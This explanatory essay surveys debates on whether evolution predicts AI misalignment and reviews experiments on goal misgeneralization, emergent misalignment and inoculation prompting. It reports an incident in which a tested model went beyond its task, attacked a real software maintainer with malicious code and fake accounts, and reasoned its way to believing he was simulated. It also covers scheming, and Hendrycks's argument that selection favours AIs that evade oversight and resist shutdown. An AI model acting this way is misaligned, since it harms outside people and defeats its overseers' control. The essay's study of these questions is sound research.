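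One commenter accepted that both accurate reasoning and the consistent pursuit of goals have an underlying logic, but asked why AI systems should acquire them at about the same time. We can't infer from a shared structure how far apart two developments will be. For example, someone who knew before the Industrial Revolution that matter and energy are equivalent might have predicted that people would soon make matter in huge quantities. They would have been wrong, because making even a small amount of matter takes an enormous amount of energy.

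### Learning that died with each generation

Pope replied in 2023 that the human jump had a cause that AI training lacks. In most species, he argues, each generation learns a great deal, but that learning is lost when it dies. Selection slightly changes the mix of genes, and the next generation starts learning from nothing. Humans got around this when they began using culture to pass on part of what they had learned.

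Pope estimates how much difference this made. A brain that updates twice a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while selection makes one. If each kind of update gathers the same amount of information, and culture keeps only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, each generation adds the equivalent of about 120,000 updates to culture and one to the genome. Pope rounds this to culture moving 100,000 times faster, which he considers conservative because a brain update probably gathers more information than a generation of selection does.

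On this account, brains improved gradually, with no sudden jump. The improvement mattered little while each generation's learning was lost, but once some of that learning could accumulate, progress sped up enormously.

AI developers have no comparable waste to recover. They put most of their computing power into a single large training run, rather than running a billion steps of learning, deleting the result and then making one small change to the training program. They usually start each new model from scratch, but each leading model uses far more computing power than the last. If every model used ten times as much as its predecessor, all the earlier ones together would have used about a ninth as much as the newest, so even perfect reuse of their training would bring only a modest gain.

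Pope thinks AI developers can learn about as much from human evolution as other carmakers could learn from EVO-Inc., an imaginary car company whose cars sometimes explode. The other carmakers investigate and find that "insane space clowns" run the company and fitted armed landmines as hubcaps. A manufacturer that uses ordinary hubcaps learns nothing about its own cars from this, and would be wrong to infer that cars generally tend to explode or to put armour between the driver and the wheels.

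He says that to repeat evolution's result for the same reasons, developers would have to build an inner learner whose objective did not include human values, give it billions of times more optimization than the outer process, and let it run unsupervised. This would be inefficient as well as dangerous. Researchers have tried two-level training with Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, a method that used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level. Later researchers removed almost all of the inner level and got about the same performance.

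Pope still thinks AI progress could become very fast in two ways. AI systems could contribute to AI research, which would produce better systems that contribute more. Or they could seek out new training data, for example by running biology experiments and learning from the results faster than human scientists do. He expects neither to release as much untapped capability as human culture did, and he thinks developers can study both in current systems.

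He also expects alignment methods to keep working during such progress. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in ability, and doubts that any of the advances would ruin any of the techniques, except techniques that depend on a network's internal structure. For instance, training from human feedback should still work after developers find a better balance between model size and data. He worries more about systems that choose their own data, because models get their values largely from data, and repeated training on their own output could have unexpected effects. Most of this evidence concerns methods people invented for models they could still supervise, so it is weaker evidence about a system that has begun to outwit its supervisors.

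### Doubts about the explanation

Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected in 2023 that nobody understands the origin of human culture well enough to support Pope's explanation. Animals already had ways to pass on what they learned. Parents teach, the young imitate, and beavers leave dams that shape their offspring's surroundings. In parts of the monkey brain, about 10% of neurons respond both when the monkey performs an action and when it sees another perform it, which suggests a considerable capacity for imitation. If passing on more learning brought such a large advantage, it is odd that animals did not evolve to do so much sooner.

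A commenter answered that these channels are far weaker than speech. An animal that copies an action doesn't learn why it works, and living with a dam doesn't teach an animal how to build one. But by Pope's own figures, brains update 1.2 billion times per generation, so culture would outpace the genome if it preserved more than about one part in 1.2 billion of what animals learn. Other species that learn by imitation probably preserve more than that, yet none of them gained capabilities as rapidly as humans did, so the amount passed on cannot be the whole explanation for the human case.

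Kulveit suggests that culture may have started a second evolutionary search, which ran across many brains at once and found fire, symbolic language and trade. The change could then have been sudden for a different reason, the discovery of something valuable to copy. He imagines a world in which repeating a particular 128-bit string casts a spell that raises an ancestor's fitness by 50%. The ancestors may have been able to copy such a string for ages before anyone stumbled on it. Some ten thousand generations of living with culture would also have selected for people's unusual talent for absorbing it, so the talent they have today doesn't show that it came first. Kulveit shares Pope's distrust of strong conclusions from evolution, but thinks we also know too little to rule out a sudden jump in AI.

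The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected that this standard of evidence would rule out most historical comparisons, because it dismisses any precedent whose mechanism is known and does not carry over exactly. He said he would learn something even from the exploding cars about whether to trust companies to notice obvious dangers. He also argued that if civilization had taken millions of years to develop, and humans had consciously pursued genetic fitness throughout, most people would find that reassuring about AI, so the actual history should be at least a slight reason for concern.

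Pope answered that a fact supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes the fact more likely. He thinks the waste of learning would almost certainly have caused the human jump, whether or not optimization has a general tendency to produce such jumps. If so, the jump is not evidence of such a tendency.

How strongly the human jump supports a general tendency depends on c, the probability that wasted learning was enough by itself to cause a jump. Assume that only wasted learning or a general tendency could cause a jump, and that a general tendency, if there is one, makes a jump certain. The human jump then multiplies the odds of a general tendency by 1/c. If c is 0.9, the odds rise by about 11%. If c is 0.5, they double, so someone who had given a general tendency a one-in-five chance (odds of 1 to 4) should now give it a one-in-three chance (odds of 1 to 2). Mowshowitz is right that the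 precedent is some evidence for a general tendency as long as Pope's explanation is uncertain. It is strong evidence only if the explanation is probably wrong, and Kulveit's objections don't show that.

### Generation, selection and accumulation

Steven Byrnes reviewed the dispute in January 2025. Byrnes, in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), agrees with Pope that natural selection is a poor model of AI training, but thinks Pope left out most of what made culture powerful. Byrnes divides progress into three ingredients:

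1. Generation produces new variants or ideas and passes them around.
2. Selection keeps the ones that work or make sense.
3. Accumulation builds further ideas on the ones that survived, with no fixed limit.

Evolution and science both have all three. Pope's argument is about how much people pass on, which belongs to generation. Like humans, language models take in vast amounts of human knowledge. Byrnes thinks the larger change comes when a system can also judge its ideas and keep building on the good ones. This would help explain why imitation led to so little in other animals, since copying a parent's behaviour does not by itself improve it.

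Byrnes gives the example of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics, despite having received no new data. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, improved in a similar way by playing chess against itself, but the rules of chess determined who won each game. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a formal proof, can provide a similar check in mathematics. Mathematicians built their subject without one, relying on a sense of whether ideas fit together, which Byrnes calls discernment. Law, economics and military strategy have no equivalent of a proof assistant, so progress there depends on discernment.

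Pope accepts that a system can learn by itself if it is better at recognising good outputs than at producing them, because it can then train on its best work. He thinks this advantage runs out in most subjects, as the scores the system gives its own work drift away from real quality. Byrnes replies that the ability to recognise good outputs can also improve with practice. He also rejects the idea that the supply of new data limits how capable an AI could become, since some scientists have learned far more than others from the same number of measurements.

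### The story of Ev

Byrnes then replaces evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who stands for AI developers. About 100,000 years ago, Ev designs humans and wants each one to have high inclusive genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and sensible innate drives, such as an aversion to injury and a liking for sweet food. She tests groups in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, people take drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, use hormonal contraception, and satisfy their urge to explore by playing video games indoors.

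Ev's humans caused this change themselves. They invented things that were absent from her tests, and these inventions changed what later generations learned and wanted. Those generations then invented more. In the terms of the earlier sections, the humans produced their own distribution shift. Byrnes expects the same of an AI that can keep generating, selecting and accumulating ideas. Experiments would keep correcting the AI's false beliefs but not its unintended goals, as in Yudkowsky's contrast between beliefs and goals.

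Pope's objection that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs does not apply to the story. Every person in it learns from scratch, and Ev is surprised because she chose the drives without foreseeing the data.

A turn also need not be instantaneous. Human brains have changed little in 100,000 years, so the growth in ability since then came from what people did with them. Byrnes therefore distinguishes this kind of progress from building bigger models and from AI systems designing better ones. He guesses that it will take AI more than a single training run, perhaps a couple of years, and doubts that people would use the time well.

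Ev could be surprised without being disappointed because, as Byrnes points out, the storyteller decides what she wants. If people replaced DNA with a more durable molecule, she might be delighted or appalled, depending on how she had defined fitness. The story makes it plausible that the goals of an AI that keeps learning would be hard to predict, but it gives no estimate of how often the result would be disastrous.

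Ev, who stands for evolution in the analogy, also left humans unsupervised for 100,000 years, while AI developers can watch their systems and intervene. A commenter added that she specified a few crude drives, whereas developers train models on court decisions, philosophy and millions of accounts of how people felt about what others did. Byrnes agrees that supervision makes a considerable difference, but he worries about what happens once AI systems work out new ideas faster than people can follow. He says that models which have not reached that stage cannot settle the question.

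### The case that alignment generalizes further

In 2024 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued, contrary to Soares, that alignment probably generalizes further than ability. As Byrnes summarises the argument, it is usually easier to know what you want than how to achieve it. For example, someone who doesn't know how to make a super-plague can still firmly oppose making one. If developers can give an AI human preferences at all, those preferences will cover many things that neither the AI nor anyone else can yet do, and the AI could ask when it was unsure.

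Millidge and Soares are partly addressing different questions. Millidge addresses whether preferences contain an answer for new situations, and they often do. Soares addresses whether the system will still act on those preferences after its understanding has changed. A model may correctly predict that people would object to a plan and carry it out anyway. Human evolution doesn't test Millidge's idea, because early humans, unlike language models, could not represent the goal they were being optimized for.

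Byrnes thinks Millidge's conclusion is reasonable while people remain involved in every step and can give feedback on each new option the AI discovers. He is less confident about a system that works alone for long periods. Developers would want it to think creatively about its assigned problem, but not about new ways to satisfy its own drives. In a 2023 discussion with Holden Karnofsky, Soares argued that such a system must think about its own thinking and that this leads it to reconsider its goals. Byrnes is unsure whether that is right. He leans towards pessimism, partly because the system's motives would have to survive repeated changes in its understanding, and no designer in history has tried to fix a learned concept as a permanent goal.

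### Faster progress in 2026

When Byrnes wrote his review, AI had not independently proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture, but it has since proved several. This removes one sign that AI lacked the ingredients of open-ended progress. However, Byrnes expected mathematics to be the least difficult subject for AI, because a proof assistant can select the valid proofs. Success in mathematics is therefore weaker evidence about subjects in which an AI must rely on its own discernment.

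Models' ability to accumulate discoveries has changed less. Byrnes wrote that public models could build on their discoveries only within a single context (the text a model can take into account at once) or when developers retrained them. This is still generally true. A model that proves a theorem does not permanently learn it, although it can save the proof for other copies to read, and developers can include the proof in later training.

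Kulveit pointed out in 2023 that GPT-4 forgot anything new once a conversation ended. This loss resembles the death of a generation more closely than Pope allows. Letting models keep what they learn during use might speed up progress considerably, but nobody has shown that the gain would be close to 100,000-fold. A commenter on Pope's essay asked whether a model's long written reasoning now acts as an inner learner. Another commenter replied that developers can train a model on that reasoning, whereas natural selection could not write an animal's experiences into its genes.

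New data on pretraining bear more directly on the speed of progress. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published figures for how well OpenAI's models predict text before their later training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed 13 models for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The test data came from OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. Log-perplexity is the average of the logarithmic error used in pretraining, so lower is better. It fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the logarithms are natural, the typical probability of the correct token grew by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

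This supports part of Soares's claim about ability, that progress can speed up abruptly. It doesn't show that a system has begun to master subjects far from its training, and the cause may be ordinary. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, AI development can accumulate potential improvements and then apply them quickly, which Pope's argument tends to understate. But two years of delayed improvements are a much smaller reserve than the learning of all past generations.

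Loss is also an imperfect guide to ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figure barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while later training and reasoning brought large gains. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, driven by models that reason before answering. Yet two broader indices, ECI and MCI, did not break from their trends when loss did. METR has proposed that loss and measured ability diverge because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

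The feedback loop that Pope allowed, in which AI speeds up AI research, has better evidence behind it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes about 80% of a recent acceleration in the company's research to AI itself. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a reason to buy more computing power for their experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks extra research labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, but calls an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate, "far from inevitable". None of this evidence depends on an analogy with evolution. Soares also said that by a sharp left turn he did not mean AI redesigning itself, although he accepted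 that this could lead to one.

All of these findings concern ability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the later reinforcement learning that teaches models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Two companies could start from the same pretrained model, and only one might train an assistant that stayed honest in unfamiliar situations, but both assistants would have the same pretraining loss.

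## What experiments on trained models show about unintended goals

Since about 2021, researchers have looked for unintended goals in AI systems directly, by training a system, changing its situation and recording what it does. These experiments test the argument from human evolution on the systems it is supposed to describe, and help researchers compare it with competing arguments.

### What each comparison predicts

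Suppose developers take a language model that already works as a polite assistant and train it further on examples in which it provides code with security holes without mentioning them. How will it behave when someone asks about a different subject?

If training a model on examples of insecure code works like natural selection, the model should pick up some goal that happened to fit the examples. If it works like breeding, the model should write insecure programs and have unplanned side effects. If it works like human learning, the result should depend on the circumstances. A student who writes faulty code for a security class learns something different from a contractor who writes it to cheat a client.

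Another comparison, from outside biology, treats a model as playing a character, which researchers call its persona. A model learns from text by and about people of every kind, so it learns which traits tend to occur together in a person. People who secretly sabotage programs are probably malicious in other ways too, so a model trained to do this might also become malicious about subjects the training never mentioned.

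| Comparison | What one would expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | A proxy lasts through training and shows when the situation changes | Systems pursue the intended goal in new situations even when a proxy fitted the training equally well |
| Selective breeding | The selected trait in conditions like the tests, with unplanned side effects | The selected trait fails to appear even in familiar conditions |
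| Learning within one lifetime | Values that depend on the order and context of reward | The same rewards produce the same values whatever the context |
| Imitation of characters | Traits that come in the combinations found in human text | Side effects that match no recognisable character |

These expectations are imprecise, and several of them can fit the same result. A result favours one expectation over another only if it would have surprised someone who held the other.

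### Game-playing agents with the wrong goal

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) presented the first experimental demonstrations of agents that stay competent in a new situation but pursue the wrong goal. One agent played CoinRun, a simple video game in which it starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the agent still got past the enemies and obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

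Another agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. As with the red doors, the training rewards had fitted color and shape equally well.

In the game closest to the human case, the agent needs a key to open each chest and earns reward only for opening chests. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so the supply of keys limited its score. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of collected keys displayed in a corner. Langosco and colleagues compare proxy goals like collecting keys to the human desire for food or love. They expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler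 than the real goal or that come up more often during training, as keys do.

They also define the difference between a wrong goal and mere incompetence. Let τ be the path an agent takes in the new situation. It might come from the pursuit of some goal R, or from some fixed rule of behaviour d that has no goal. These two explanations give the path the probabilities

p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals

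p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible rules

where η is the plausibility of each goal or rule beforehand. Goal misgeneralization means that the agent earns little reward and that p_agt(τ) is larger than p_dev(τ). The researchers checked this on paths in a small grid. A path to the place where the goal used to be had a probability above 99.9% of coming from something with a goal. For an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved, the figure was about 7%. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so in the games they inferred goals from behaviour.

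One reward can produce two different proxies in the same system. The CoinRun agent had an "actor", which chose its moves, and a "critic", which learned to predict future reward and whose predictions trained the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall at the end of the level. When the researchers made that wall passable, the actor went through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases. If human values also form in stages, with innate rewards training expectations and those expectations training behaviour, each stage could introduce its own error.

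These experiments show that gradient descent can produce a competent system with the wrong goal, so the claim no longer depends on the analogy with human evolution. They don't show how often this happens in ordinary training, because Langosco and colleagues designed the games so that pursuing a proxy would also earn the reward during training. They also don't show that the agents search internally for ways to reach a goal, as a mesa-optimizer would.

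When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, agents were much more likely to pursue the coin. Agents relied on location for longer in a maze where the reward was cheese in the upper right corner. When training placed the cheese randomly within an area around that corner, they still used location as a guide until the area was quite large.

The agents in these experiments learned from scratch, so the proxy goals they learned are weaker evidence about language models, which already have most of their concepts when reinforcement learning begins.

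### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Betley and colleagues took a model that had already had safety training and trained it further on insecure programs. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave misaligned answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored" and became more likely to promote anti-human views. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on other bad examples, such as risky financial advice, also produces it.

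*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3% to 46.2%. The researchers then adjusted the model's internal activity in a direction that had corresponded to honesty before this training. This raised the honesty score to 79.4%, higher than at the start, although 24.2% of the answers were still misaligned. The model had kept its representation of honesty, but the training had changed how the model used it.

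The analogy with human evolution gave little reason to expect this result. It usually describes a proxy that agrees with the objective in training and departs from it later. These models learned the behaviour in the examples, but also extended it to subjects the examples did not cover. The analogy with breeding allows for unplanned side effects but gives no way to predict which ones will occur. If models imitate characters, the side effects can be predicted, because someone who sabotages code or gives reckless advice is likely to be unpleasant elsewhere.

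Some data fit that explanation less easily. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model to express unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. This also caused emergent misalignment, although the answers were harmless. They suggest that the model treats such answers as a sign of bad intent. That may be true, but the explanation is hard to refute if even harmless answers can count as signs of bad intent.

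Forgetting is another possible explanation, since the new training may overwrite the model's safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum and found that even the answers with the most votes made the models broadly misaligned, though those with the fewest votes made them worse. Forgetting would explain why the answers with the most votes caused any misalignment. It doesn't explain why Tan and colleagues found emergent misalignment in models trained on unpopular tastes but not in models trained on popular ones.

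Zhang and colleagues compared misaligned models with the pretrained models they came from, question by question. If the safety training had simply worn off, the two should behave alike. Their overall harmlessness scores usually differed, and the average correlation between their scores across questions was about 0.3, which accounts for only about 9% of the variation. A model's earlier state still mattered, because its internal activity on a question before the narrow training predicted 20% to 50% of the variation in scores afterwards.

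Earlier work cited by Zhang and colleagues also suggests that models learn general misalignment more easily than misalignment confined to one subject. This resembles the argument that training favours goals with short descriptions, since "give bad advice" is shorter than "give bad advice, but only about money". Hubinger and colleagues used that argument to explain human drives, so part of their reasoning applies here even though the evolutionary explanation does not.

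Zhang and colleagues also varied the size of the training steps over time to see whether a model could learn the risky financial advice without becoming broadly misaligned. Among models that had learned the advice equally well, no schedule did noticeably better than another. In most of their runs, misalignment rose as the model learned the narrow data better. They did not vary the order of the training examples, so the result provides little evidence on whether the order of experiences shapes a model's values, as shard theory would suggest.

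All of these studies used examples that researchers had chosen, mostly for being bad, and some used other language models to grade the answers. They show what a model can learn from data with a high concentration of such examples, but not that an ordinary assistant has the same goals.

### Changing how the prompt describes the behaviour

Tan and colleagues left a model's training examples unchanged but put a short instruction above them that asked for the unwanted behaviour. They trained the model this way and removed the instruction before testing, a method they call inoculation prompting.

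The simplest experiment used mathematics questions with answers in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers later answered other questions the same way. But if every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to answer in English, still often in capitals. When the examples instead began with an instruction to capitalize, the model learned to answer in Spanish without the capitals.

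The method also greatly reduced emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code, cheating at tasks or unpopular tastes, when the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" was added during training. The models still learned the narrow behaviour. For example, a model trained on insecure code still wrote it without the instruction, but was much less likely to be malicious in other contexts.

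Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the training examples less surprising, which leaves less for gradient descent to change. For example, suppose an instruction raises the probability of the correct word from 0.1 to 0.9. The network computes this probability, p, from a score, and the slope of the usual logarithmic error with respect to that score is p − 1. The slope therefore goes from −0.9 to −0.1, so training pushes the score up only a ninth as hard.

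Natural selection has no obvious counterpart to this effect. If two animals behave the same way and leave the same number of offspring, selection favours their genes equally, and describing the behaviour differently doesn't change what their offspring inherit. The closest parallel in biology is a conditional trait, such as fur that grows long only in the cold. Similarly, a model might learn to behave badly only when given the instruction.

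The effect depends on the model understanding what the instruction means, not just on a cue being present in training and absent afterwards. Tan and colleagues also trained models on insecure code with a meaningless string of characters, and with an instruction that resembled a successful one but did not mention faulty code. Both were present throughout training and removed afterwards, but neither prevented emergent misalignment. In another experiment, they taught a model that a character called Alice always writes in capitals. The instruction "You are Alice" could then suppress the learning of capitals, which it could not do before the model knew about Alice. Evolution and selective breeding have no equivalent, because genes cannot understand instructions and a breeder cannot explain one to a fox.

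A child who is told that a card game calls for bluffing does not usually conclude that lying is fine. The result therefore fits the comparison with human learning, in which context matters. It fits at least as well with the idea that models imitate characters, since an assistant that writes bad code because someone asked it to play a villain has given little evidence that its own character is villainous.

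Developers who know roughly which bad behaviour their training might reward can therefore limit the damage with a sentence of text. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that the more strongly an instruction brings out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it suppresses that behaviour afterwards. This lets developers compare instructions without training a model on each. Finding a strong instruction can be difficult. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions often failed to bring out the bad behaviour, perhaps because the model refused harmful requests. The researchers had to try ten rewordings, and the best was an instruction to play "a villainous and wicked advisor".

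A prompt can also still bring out some of the misbehaviour after training. Tan and colleagues found that a model could still become broadly misaligned when told that it wrote insecure code, even though its training had used a different instruction and this one did not ask for malice. They cannot fully explain this. Their experiments trained models to imitate fixed examples. In reinforcement learning, a model instead produces its own answers, so an instruction that invites cheating may lead it to cheat more during training.

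### A commercial model that attacked real people

Experiments with deliberately bad data don't show whether a company's normal training produces unintended goals, but an incident in July 2026 offers some evidence. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) reports that the model instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The attack caused no real-world harm.

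Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, a model went beyond its test and affected real people or organisations. The model had internet access during the test, and its usual safeguards against hacking were off.

The model had written that the maintainer was part of the simulation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether this belief caused the attack. They restarted the task just before the malicious submission, with a simulator in place of the internet. They also edited the model's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test.

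After about four edits, the model usually said that an attack would be harmful and outside the task when the researchers asked it directly. But it kept attacking in every run they observed, even after 16 edits. When they also explicitly told it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 runs.

The model gave poor reasons for thinking the maintainer was simulated. For instance, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid reasons supported the conclusion that let the attack continue. They call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training had favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

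In four incidents that Anthropic investigated, Claude had some excuse for the mistake, because its instructions described a simulation without internet access but a setup error had connected it to the real internet.

The behaviour resembles the evolutionary story in that a tendency to complete the task, useful in training, continued where it could do serious harm. But if training rewarded solving challenges regardless of method, the model was doing what it had been rewarded for, and the fault was in the reward. Outsiders cannot tell a faulty reward from goal misgeneralization without the training records.

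The analogy with human learning may explain more of the incident. The model answered questions about harm correctly but acted differently during a long task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have generalized less well to long tasks than to direct questions. This is roughly what one would expect from shard theory, which ties values to the situations in which they formed. The model could also have learned from text to talk itself into convenient beliefs, as people do. The incident doesn't show which explanation is right.

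Other models behaved similarly. In the reconstructed incident, six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the mismatch between the models' answers and their actions was clear in just three.

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a chance to attack someone outside the task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models did so in at most 1%. When Mythos 5 made no attempt, its written reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, whereas for most of the other models it was mainly about the attack being harmful or outside the task.

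Later Anthropic models did much better, but they also recognised far more often that the challenge was a test of alignment, while Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment. GPT-6 Astra's rate is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs it stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

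### Updating on successes as well as failures

Most conversations with AI assistants go well. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, said in a December 2025 talk about Yudkowsky and Soares's book that people should take this into account, not just the failures. Many people became more worried in 2023 when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, behaved strangely. Carlsmith said they should become less worried when later assistants do not behave like that.

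By the rules of probability, if a serious failure would be evidence that current training methods produce alien goals, then the absence of one is evidence against that hypothesis. For example, someone might give the hypothesis a 50% chance, and think there is an 80% chance of seeing a serious failure by now if it is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Seeing a failure should raise their confidence to 67%, and seeing none should lower it to 25%.

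Carlsmith thinks AI systems will plausibly have somewhat alien motives, but doesn't think this is enough for disaster. Image classifiers can mistake a subtly altered picture of a gorilla for a school bus, which no person would do. They still generalize reasonably well to ordinary new pictures. An AI might likewise behave oddly in some unfamiliar situations without attempting anything catastrophic in the ones that matter.

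He also argued that if models had alien goals and were becoming able to scheme, some should have reasoned that they wanted a world humans would find worthless and so ought to take over. Researchers had found scheming connected with cheating at tasks, and some that involved a model valuing its own survival, but they had not yet found this kind of reasoning. He said he would change his mind if such cases appeared, perhaps within six months.

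The attack by Mythos 5 came about seven months later. By Carlsmith's standard, it should count as a worse failure than Sydney's odd conversations. But the model was pursuing its assigned task, by means its testers had not allowed, and did not reject human goals in general. The incident is therefore stronger evidence that training fails to enforce limits than that models have hidden, alien goals.

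Soares would reply, as in his OpenMind story, that current models have not yet faced the shift that matters. If a model with alien goals would behave well until that shift, then good behaviour now is nearly as likely under the pessimistic hypothesis as under the optimistic one.

This reply can justify a small update when models behave well, but it can't justify ignoring the good behaviour. Suppose a pessimist thinks current models have a 95% chance of behaving well if their goals are alien and a 98% chance if they are not. Starting from an even chance that the goals are alien, good behaviour lowers the pessimist's confidence only to about 49%, while a failure raises it to about 71%. The failure can legitimately count for more because the pessimist expected failures to be rare. Someone who expected many failures from current models, and cites each one as confirmation, has to give more weight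 to the successes.

When an audience member asked whether developers can rely on lessons from current models carrying over to systems capable of dangerous scheming, Carlsmith answered, "I think we can't." A scheming model would be trying to mislead its testers, so developers need another way to rule out scheming before they can trust the test results. He said this problem has no parallel in evolution, because humans who use contraception never hid the tendency from natural selection.

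Another questioner worried, much as Soares does, that a small difference in values could matter more in a system that searches through a huge number of options. Carlsmith agreed that this was a concern. He hoped developers could train a model to refuse certain actions, such as resisting shutdown, because a small error in which actions it refuses may do less harm than a small error in a goal that a powerful system pursues as far as it can.

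Carlsmith also wants developers to avoid changing a system's abilities and its opportunities at the same time. He used the analogy of sending a copy of a human brain on a dangerous mission. Its supervisors could get to know it well beforehand, but that would help them much less if they gave it an intelligence-enhancing drug on the day it left. Developers could similarly test a model at a fixed level of ability and only then give it more freedom. He conceded that a very fast rise in ability would make this much harder.

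## Natural selection acting on AI systems themselves

The arguments so far compare training a network to evolution, but another argument holds that AI systems will literally evolve. If they differ, get copied and compete, the systems that spread most will become the most common, whatever their developers intended. This is a claim about populations of models and agents, so the differences between gradient descent and natural selection don't count against it. It depends instead on who decides which systems get copied, and on what grounds.

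### Whether AI systems meet the conditions

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in reproduction, but it doesn't require DNA. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety checks whether AI meets each condition.

AI systems differ because companies train different models and customers adapt them to different jobs. They also inherit traits. Developers often make a new version by modifying an old one, and even when they train from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training environments that worked before. Some models spread more than others because customers use them more, developers build on them and competitors imitate them.

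Suppose two assistants each have half the market, and use of the first grows by 20% a year while use of the second grows by 10%. After a year, the first has about 52% of the market (0.60 / (0.60 + 0.55)). If the first assistant also flatters its users more, flattery has become more common without anyone trying to increase it.

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), accept that AI meets these conditions but consider it a marginal case of natural selection. Animals inherit mostly from their parents and change in small steps, whereas AI companies borrow from many competitors at once, sometimes redesign a system completely, and can partly predict what a change will do.

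Web browsers meet the conditions for natural selection too. Hendrycks describes how Internet Explorer lost its users to Chrome and Microsoft then built its next browser on the same underlying technology. Browsers evolved in this sense without threatening anyone, so the danger depends on which traits selection favours.

### Why Hendrycks expects selfish AI

Hendrycks argues that competition will favour harmful traits:

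1. Companies and countries compete, so they hand more and more decisions to AI, which is cheaper and faster than people. After months without a needed correction, they stop checking.
2. They adopt whichever agents get the best results.
3. Some harmful traits help an agent get results or stay in use.
4. Those traits therefore spread, even if some developers avoid them, because less careful developers outcompete the careful ones.
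5. AI systems eventually design their own successors, and people lose their influence over which traits spread.

For the third step, Hendrycks compares an agent that never breaks the law with one that only avoids getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes do better and never has to do worse. An agent that people can easily switch off is also more likely to be switched off than one that a company's daily work depends on. An agent that only seems useful may sell as well as one that is actually useful.

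Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends it. A cuckoo that lays its eggs in another bird's nest is selfish in this way. But Hendrycks also counts many cases in which an AI takes over a person's job, and by that standard a tractor that replaces farm workers is selfish too. Because the definition is so broad, it is easier to show that selfish AI will spread but harder to infer that it will be dangerous.

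Hendrycks argues that competition already erodes safety, and cites as evidence the move from programs with explicit rules, such as the chess computer Deep Blue, to language models whose abilities surprise their developers. This move shows that developers gave up transparency for performance, but not that the systems became more deceptive or power-seeking.

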